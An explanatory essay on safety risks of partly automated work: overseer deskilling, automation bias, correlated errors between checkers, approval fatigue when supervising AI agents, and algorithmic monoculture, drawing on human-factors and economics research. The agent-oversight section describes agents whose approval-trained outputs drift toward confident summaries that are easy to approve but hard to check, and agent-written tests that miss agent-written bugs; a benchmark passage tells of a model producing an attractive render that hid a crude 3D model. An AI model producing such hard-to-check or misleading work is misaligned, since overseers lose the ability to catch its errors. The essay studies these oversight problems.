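# Safety risks of partly automated work before general AI: lost skills, shared failures and missing human checks

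## What partial automation is and how duplicated work catches errors

In partial automation, AI does some of the cognitive steps of a task and people do, direct or check the rest. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan on which software has already marked suspicious regions, and a programmer approving code that a model wrote. This division of work carries three safety risks. People who check the AI may lose the skill to catch its errors, organisations that use similar models may all fail on the same cases, and employers may cut the duplicated human work that used to catch mistakes. These risks can arise without general AI, meaning a system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a person, and without a system that has aims of its own.

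In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturer's legal department handles about a thousand supplier contracts a year. Until recently, a paralegal drafted each contract and two lawyers read it separately before anyone signed it. Now a language model writes the draft, a second AI tool compares it with the company's standard terms and marks whatever looks wrong, and one lawyer reads the result and approves it. That lawyer is the *overseer*, the person responsible for noticing and correcting an automated system's errors.

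A lawyer who oversees an AI drafting tool has to do more than sign its contracts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and step in when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. They describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before. At the first, handover, the lawyer can take the work back and draft by hand when the model fails. At the second, error detection, the lawyer can spot a bad clause in a draft that otherwise looks finished. At the third, synergy, the lawyer overrules the tool where it is wrong and leaves it alone where it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn about making a person responsible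 for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, which is roughly the position of a lawyer with four minutes per contract.

All three levels rely on *checking skill*, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated aid. The kind of error must be specified because a lawyer who still easily notices a wrong delivery date may have lost the ability to notice a missing cap on liability. *Deskilling* is the loss, through lack of practice, of a person's ability to do or check a task unaided.

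Even a simple tool can cause lost skills, shared failures and missing checks if people rely on it. Suppose a tool only compares clauses with a template. If it is right often enough that the lawyers stop reading indemnity clauses themselves, they fall out of practice at reading them. If forty other companies buy the same tool, a mistake in the template gets into their contracts too. If the finance director decides that the second lawyer is no longer needed, the second reading stops. A more capable tool gives people better reasons to rely on it for more of the job, but it also makes fewer mistakes, which is the first argument for automation.

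### How much work people hand to AI

In late 2026, AI could do much more work than people actually give it.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the first. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and completes the whole project itself. Human evaluators compare its version with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's by that standard.

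In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, which the company launched in November 2026, at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

The 41.3% applies only to the kinds of projects in the index, not to all jobs or all remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, projects whose results take time to show, and some technical work, such as back-end programming, that evaluators could not easily inspect on a web page. About six in ten deliverables from the best model on the list would not satisfy the client, and someone has to be able to identify them.

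Actual use has grown much more slowly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 39.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. AI assisted with 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1%, and workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours. Weekly use was almost the same in a separate government survey. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven job tasks by March 2026, but 30% of those users had not used it in the previous week, so between 38% and 39% of all workers had used it that week.

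The best source on AI use in individual tasks is a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they perform and which of those AI regularly helps with. Chat logs are a poorer guide because the software that sorts them usually has no data on the user's occupation. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". For two in five tasks, more than 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it. That share exceeds half for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the researchers' own summary, Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and it exceeds 70% for none.

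The same summary compares AI use with earlier predictions of where AI would be useful. Use is well below the predictions where records are sensitive or errors have serious consequences. For example, 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%. Workers also use AI less than predicted to examine documents for accuracy and compliance. So up to the spring of 2026, people were slower to hand over at least this kind of checking than the technology would have allowed.

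Workers who use AI change little of what it produces. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, reported in Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), respondents kept 66% of AI outputs as they came or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. Light editing may mean that the output was good, but Epoch AI cautions against reading it as a measure of quality. A fifth of respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. When one person did the task and another read the result, two people had a chance to notice a mistake, but now there may be only one.

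The newest survey, the polling company Gallup's November report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), found that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. This is weak evidence for or against skill loss, since people can work as hard as before on different tasks.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, while the share of work hours with AI assistance rose by roughly half in a little under two years. Most workplaces have so far relied on AI only lightly. Bick and colleagues expect workers to use it more heavily, because those who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

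### What a second check is worth

*Redundancy* means that two or more people or systems do or check the same work, so that one can catch what another misses. A standard form in medicine is *double reading*, in which two readers, usually radiologists, examine the same medical image. The legal department had redundancy when two lawyers read every contract.

How much the second reading buys depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of errors that each checker misses, say 10%. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by the first lawyer gives no hint about whether the second will miss too, both miss p × p, or 1%. Real checkers rarely behave like this. *Correlated errors* are errors that fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and the correlation r measures how strongly they do so, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The share of errors that gets past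 both checkers is then

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would give, and the second is the extra overlap. At r = 1 the total is exactly p, because two checkers who always miss the same errors catch no more than one would.

| Correlation r | Errors that both miss, at p = 10% | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
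| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the year's thousand drafts contain 200 serious errors, two lawyers who make mistakes independently let 2 of them through. At r = 0.5 they let through 11, although each lawyer is as good as before, so testing them one at a time would show no difference.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated without a cause as obvious as a shared model. Suppose both lawyers catch every plain mistake, but one error in five is so subtle that each lawyer misses it half the time, independently of the other. Each lawyer then misses 10% of errors overall. Both miss a quarter of the subtle errors, or 5% of all errors, so r is 0.44. The old arrangement with two lawyers therefore probably never had r = 0 either. A fair test compares the AI arrangement with what two lawyers actually achieved, which is a lower standard than the top row of the table.

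Two AI systems can share a weakness in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and the model made an attractive picture with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the geometry, and AI agents still operate such software badly, whether they are producing the work or grading it. The legal department faces the same danger if its drafting model and its checking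 tool are versions of one product. Researchers have also measured how large r is between models from different companies.

Each of the three risks changes a different part of the formula. Deskilling raises p. If lack of practice pushes the lawyer's miss rate from 10% to 30% while the tool's stays at 10%, and the two remain independent, 3% of errors get through instead of 1%. When the tool is down, 30% get through instead of 10%. An organisation's *reserve* is the checking skill or independent checking it can use at once when its usual automated check fails. This department has let its reserve shrink without seeing much change in its ordinary results.

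Shared models raise r, and so does *automation bias*, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss problems that the system does not flag. If a lawyer reads only the passages that the tool has marked, the second check cannot catch anything the tool missed.

Correlation between organisations does a different kind of damage. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models. A *shared component* is a model, dataset, cloud service or update on which several outwardly separate systems depend. Let p now stand for the chance that one company's whole process lets a particular bad clause through. If two companies each have p = 10%, moving from r = 0 to r = 1 raises the share of such clauses that both miss from 1% to 10%. When both miss a clause, neither can notice the other's mistake or help correct it. Each company's own failure rate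 stays at 10%, so a company cannot detect the change from its own record alone.

When two checkers are independent, removing one raises the share of errors that get through from 1% to 10%. At r = 0.5 the share rises from 5.5% to 10%, and at r = 1 it doesn't change. A department whose lawyer has drifted into agreeing with the tool will therefore correctly find that the lawyer adds little, which gives it an incentive to abolish the lawyer's reading when it could instead make that reading independent again.

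Automation can also let fewer errors through. If a tool misses 2% of errors and the lawyer working alongside it misses 30%, together they miss 0.6%, compared with 1% for two independent lawyers who each miss 10%. A tool that misses only 0.5% does better than either pair even when used alone, as long as it doesn't fail.

People disagree about which of these cases is typical. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because it takes over the practice that keeps overseers competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. Others think the benefits of accurate tools outweigh what people lose, and some of them would automate the checking too because they consider humans less reliable.

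## The case that automation weakens the people who supervise it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic warning about automation in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It is a five-page paper on industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that engineers who automate a process to get rid of human error can end up with more trouble from the operator, because of the work automation leaves the operator to do.

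### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates every task he or she knows how to automate, which removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the rare, hard ones. The operator's remaining work is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controller may perform like a beginner. Such a person also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something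 has already gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, which also depends on practice. People recall knowledge faster when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought operators would understand or remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

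An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this and must act on very little information.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can signal abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

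Even an alert overseer may be unable to check a computer's decisions properly. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so the person cannot verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls the overseer's job "an impossible task". She adds that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on operator training because the work provides so little practice.

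Her argument applies with less force to some systems. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, it can shut down automatically and nobody has to take over. If alarms go off throughout the day, operators get plenty of practice. Some of the research she cites also favours automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She gives no estimate of how often automation makes a plant more dangerous overall.

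Office work can give the overseer more time than plant control does. A contract does not change while a lawyer reads it, so the lawyer can take two hours to understand it if the employer allows it. But errors in a contract can be harder to see. A plant in trouble will sooner or later produce abnormal readings, whereas a language model that leaves out a cap on liability still produces a fluent contract. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but errors in fluent text are often not obvious.

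### Lost skill, lost awareness and deference

Her argument contains three ways for an overseer to fail, which people often confuse. The first is loss of skill, as when a lawyer who has not drafted an indemnity clause for five years no longer recognises a bad one. The second is a lack of *situation awareness*, an up-to-date grasp of what is going on. A lawyer who still has the skill might join a negotiation in its ninth round, after an AI agent has handled the first eight, and approve a clause that contradicts a concession from round three. The third is automation bias, as when a lawyer passes an error because the checking tool did not flag it, but would have caught it in an unmarked draft.

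A manager could find out which problem a lawyer has by planting an error in a contract and having the lawyer read it from scratch, with plenty of time and no tool. A lawyer who has lost the skill will miss the error, but one who merely lost track of a negotiation or defers to the tool will find it. A refresher course would teach either of those two lawyers a skill they already have.

Skills take time to fade, so experiments lasting an hour or two can reveal little about deskilling. They can, however, measure changes in people's awareness and how far people defer to a machine.

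### When the automation stops working

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Psychologists have tested this by giving people different degrees of automation for the same task and, in some experiments, then switching the automation off. A system with a low degree of automation might only collect or sort information, while one with a high degree chooses an action or carries it out.

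The table pools 18 such experiments and gives the results as rank correlations (Kendall's tau). A value of +1 would mean the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 would mean it fell with every step, and 0 would mean it moved in no consistent direction.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
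| Performance after a breakdown, when people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except workload differ from zero at the 5% level in one-sided tests. The direction is what Bainbridge would have predicted, but the correlations do not show how large the effects are. Each experiment contributed only a ranking of its conditions, so a takeover that was two seconds slower could count the same as one that ended in a crash. All but four of the experiments used students as participants, and none gave people practice with automation failures beforehand.

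The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. The correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This would be worrying for AI that drafts, recommends and acts, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same team ran both.

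The figure for situation awareness is harder to interpret. Five of the eleven experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness. Some experiments tested what participants knew about the state of the system. Others inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes that automation bias can also cause, such as failing to notice a problem that the automation had missed.

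Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, nobody can estimate the risk in a hospital or a power plant from these correlations, though this doesn't show the risk is small.

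Results from more realistic settings vary too. In research that Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies of partly automated cars found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but that findings on drivers' mental workload conflict. Automation can therefore reduce awareness, but how much depends on what people do with the attention it frees.

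### When people defer to the machine

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both in pilots who flew simulated flights in modern cockpits. They attribute both to people using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information.

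Faded skills, which might cause experienced pilots to miss a problem, can hardly explain the results in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same line of research, because the 80 students tested had only just learned their task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and displayed the recommended response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

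Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3%. Students with it missed 2.44, or 41%, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

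Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Skitka's averages imply that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The aid was worth having if all mistakes are equally bad, but it did more harm than good if a mistake during a failure is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. In a plant or an aircraft, mistakes during these rare failures can easily be that much worse.

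Skitka also tested whether a second crew member helps. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others formed 48 pairs. One member of each pair handled the controls as pilot. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, the students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

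The pairs did not come close to this, perhaps because both members relied on the same aid. Each may also have made less effort because someone else was watching, and the arithmetic took up some of the co-pilot's attention. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A companion NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots in a simulator, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

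Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect on errors, and telling students that they must verify the instructions had no significant effect. Explaining the two kinds of error to them in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not omission errors. An employer who adds a reminder to the instructions should therefore expect it to do very little to reduce automation bias.

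Another of Skitka's experiments helps explain why people follow wrong advice. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer and generally followed whichever source was more reliable. People can weigh the two sources sensibly when they see both. Skitka concludes that commission errors in the flight task came mainly from not looking at the other information.

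Wrong automated suggestions can also mislead medical experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen these ratings and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

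These percentages measure how often a second checker catches the first one's mistake, but not how much of the failure the AI caused. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate even without it. A wrong rating is also not necessarily a missed cancer, since it can be too high or too low.

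The simulated AI was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, probably far more often than a hospital would accept. If a radiologist corrects a fifth of the AI's errors, about 19% of all cases end up wrong when the AI is wrong in 24% of them, compared with 1.6% when it is wrong in 2%. The experiment therefore exaggerates how many errors would remain with a good system. It might also understate how strongly people defer to a good system, because radiologists who rarely see it fail have less reason to check it.

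Eye tracking shows more directly what readers do. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that recorded readers' gaze as they examined mammograms with AI assistance. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixated less often and spent less time looking. This fits Skitka's conclusion that people often make mistakes because they do not look.

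The medical evidence that relying on AI causes harm is still thin. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised nine studies of AI in diagnosis and judged that this evidence came from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. In one of them, a trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. There is good evidence that automation bias exists, since both students and experts show it in quite different tasks, but its size in everyday work with accurate AI is still largely unknown.

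### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and may stop to ask permission. The person who assigns the task usually also oversees the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to this arrangement. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and presents no new data.

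Mitchell and colleagues first describe *approval fatigue*. An agent that asks permission for each consequential action may ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and nearly every request is harmless, so users stop looking closely at what they approve. Bainbridge's operators struggled because almost nothing happened, whereas these users have to respond constantly. In both cases, dangerous events are so rare that people who watch closely seldom catch one.

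The volume of output adds to the problem, because an agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. Much of this output is dense, and some of it changes or disappears before the user reads it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be practically impossible to answer.

A small exercise suggests how demanding close checking is, even with much simpler material. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. Working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases seemed better to them.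 The time limit was artificial, but an employer who wants AI to keep saving time has a reason to set a similar one.

People with too much to check take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can produce both a bug and a test that misses it. A programmer who looks only at the test results then adds no independent check.

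Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could get worse over time. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries and simplified plans without examining them, training can favour systems that produce more of these, which are easier to approve and harder to check. This can happen without any system aiming to deceive, as long as developers treat approval as a sign of good work. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

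They sum up their case as "Oversight degrades the overseer", which combines problems that need different evidence. A programmer who approves a bad change because the tests passed is showing deference, but may still be able to find the bug. A programmer who no longer understands a codebase because an agent has rewritten most of it has lost awareness of the situation. Neither example shows that the programmer's skill has declined, which would take tests of unaided performance over time. The case that approval fatigue and shortcuts occur is fairly strong and doesn't depend on a decline in skill, since both can arise in a user's first week with an agent.

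### Objections to the case

One objection Mitchell and colleagues address is that the effects are modest and temporary. People learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may learn when to trust agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise its actions, which requires keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They add that AI may improve too quickly for people to adapt.

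The comparison with search engines is a good reply, but the evidence of cognitive decline offered with it is weaker. It includes users' accounts of losing focus and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people can still catch errors. The experiments on automation bias are better evidence that people don't adapt easily. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about the bias, but they missed just as many events that the automation didn't flag.

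Others think the problem lies mainly in the tools, and that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are design changes. But they argue that explanations still require attention from people who have little to spare, can be wrong, and can make users more likely to accept the system's answer. No interface fully removes the fatigue of a long session or gives users expertise they lack. The failure of the "Verify" prompt supports their argument, but the prompt was a very simple intervention. Its failure is weak evidence about a design that makes people record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

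A third objection is that progress in alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws and safety frameworks require oversight anyway. They also doubt that training on human preferences can solve the problem, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers encourage them to rely too much on the system.

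The legal point shows that people will have to supervise AI, not that they can do it well. The reply also mostly doesn't address a more modest version of the objection, which is that human oversight will matter less, even if AI is imperfect, once its errors are rare enough to outweigh the decline in people's ability to catch them. If an overseer goes from catching 90% of an AI's errors to catching 40%, six times as many get through. An AI that made a tenth as many errors would more than make up for this, provided that its remaining errors were no more harmful than the earlier ones.

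## The case that shared models make separate organisations fail together

An overseer who defers to a faulty tool harms one organisation, but if many organisations use the same tool, the fault can harm all of them at once. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that organisations can be worse off sharing an algorithm even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than their own judgment. The farming comparison suggests a narrower risk, in which a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times and makes them much worse in a crisis.

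### How two firms can lose by using a better algorithm

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that worth directly. Each firm can have its own evaluator rank the candidates independently, or it can use a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

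Suppose there are three candidates, and the best is worth 100 to either firm while the others are worth nothing. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, here 2 for a human evaluator and 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 60.2%. The table gives the average value a firm gets from its hire.

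| | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.3 | 43.8 |

Each firm gets more by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both choose it and get 43.8, when they could have got 44.2 by keeping their own evaluators.

The loss comes from the second hire. The firm that hires second can get the best candidate only if the first firm has passed that person over. When that happens, an independent evaluator finds the best candidate 73% of the time. A second firm using the shared algorithm has to take the runner-up from the same ranking that put the wrong person first, and the runner-up is the best candidate 69% of the time. Overall, sharing raises the chance that the first hire is the best candidate by 3.1 percentage points and lowers the chance that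 the second hire is by 3.9.

The general theorem covers rankings whose accuracy can vary. Their probabilities must change smoothly with accuracy, they must approach the true order as accuracy rises, and greater accuracy must improve the average top candidate (or at least not worsen it, if some candidates have already gone). It also needs two more interesting conditions:

- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list.
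- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does. Yet both firms would do better if they both used their own evaluators.

If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose competitor uses it prefers its own evaluator, because the first condition makes an independent ranking more valuable. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. Two firms that share the algorithm at that accuracy each get what a firm would get by using its own evaluator against a competitor with the algorithm. By the second condition, this is less than each would get if both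 used their own evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms choose it but are still worse off than if both had used their own evaluators.

The theorem's conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every reasonable model of ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can even do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. So the theorem shows that the loss is possible, but doesn't show that it is common.

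The loss can also be very small. In the example above, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. If the algorithm were less accurate, at least one firm would not use it, and if it were more accurate, both firms would be better off with it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own calculations, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. They also show that the loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than it brings in.

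Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, limit how much value can be lost when firms each choose their advice selfishly, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They assume that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The best achievable total is then at most twice what the firms get. They find this reassuring, though firms could still lose up to half the achievable value. If sources can instead be systematically wrong without restriction, the loss has no limit. People usually fear this kind of error from a shared model.

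### When every employer turns away the same person

The people an algorithm judges can lose more than the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes how one firm after another rejected a job applicant, Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

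Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman use the term *systemic exclusion* for cases where many decision-makers shut the same person out of an important kind of opportunity, such as jobs or loans. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that other writers call this "outcome homogenization" or "algorithmic blackballing". Creel and Hellman are concerned about many employers applying the same foolish hiring rule, because the people it rejects then have hardly anywhere else to apply. They do not think a single employer with such a rule necessarily wrongs the people it rejects, who can apply elsewhere. They think systemic exclusion matters even if the excluded people do not belong to any one race, sex or other recognised group, so an algorithm could pass the usual fairness tests and still cause the harm.

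Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the idea into something researchers can measure. A person suffers a *systemic failure* if every system they deal with fails them. The measure of homogenization is

H = (share of people whom all systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers and their errors are independent, 0.1% of sound borrowers will be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 2%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected by chance, is 20. An H of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

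Their *component-sharing hypothesis* is that systems built from the same components, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. To test this for data, they trained models either on identical records or on separate records from the same source. Identical records generally, but not always, led to more systemic failures. The models' error rates were nearly the same in both arrangements, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

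Sharing a base model gave mixed results. With photographs of faces, models that started from a shared base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what was predicted. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the base model's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. With text, systems that left the shared base unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top had more overlapping failures than systems that retrained the whole base, as predicted. Overall, the experiments are stronger evidence that sharing data makes systems fail together than that sharing models does. Each model also had a different task, such as predicting employment or health insurance, so the experiments do not directly show what happens when ten employers screen the same applicants for similar jobs.

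*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all misjudge the same person. Sometimes the error depends on random choices made during training, and retraining with new ones can produce a model that gets the person right. In other cases the dataset contains nobody like that person, and every model trained on it is likely to fail however often developers retrain it.

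For example, suppose well-qualified people with unusual careers make up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and it takes about 460 records to reduce that chance below 1%. If ten employers train their own models on the same 100 records, a person from this group does not get ten separate chances, because any gap in the records affects all ten models. With ten independent samples of 100, at least one would almost certainly include someone from the group.

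### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 theorem) think critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. A firm that cannot get its first choice moves down its list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all.

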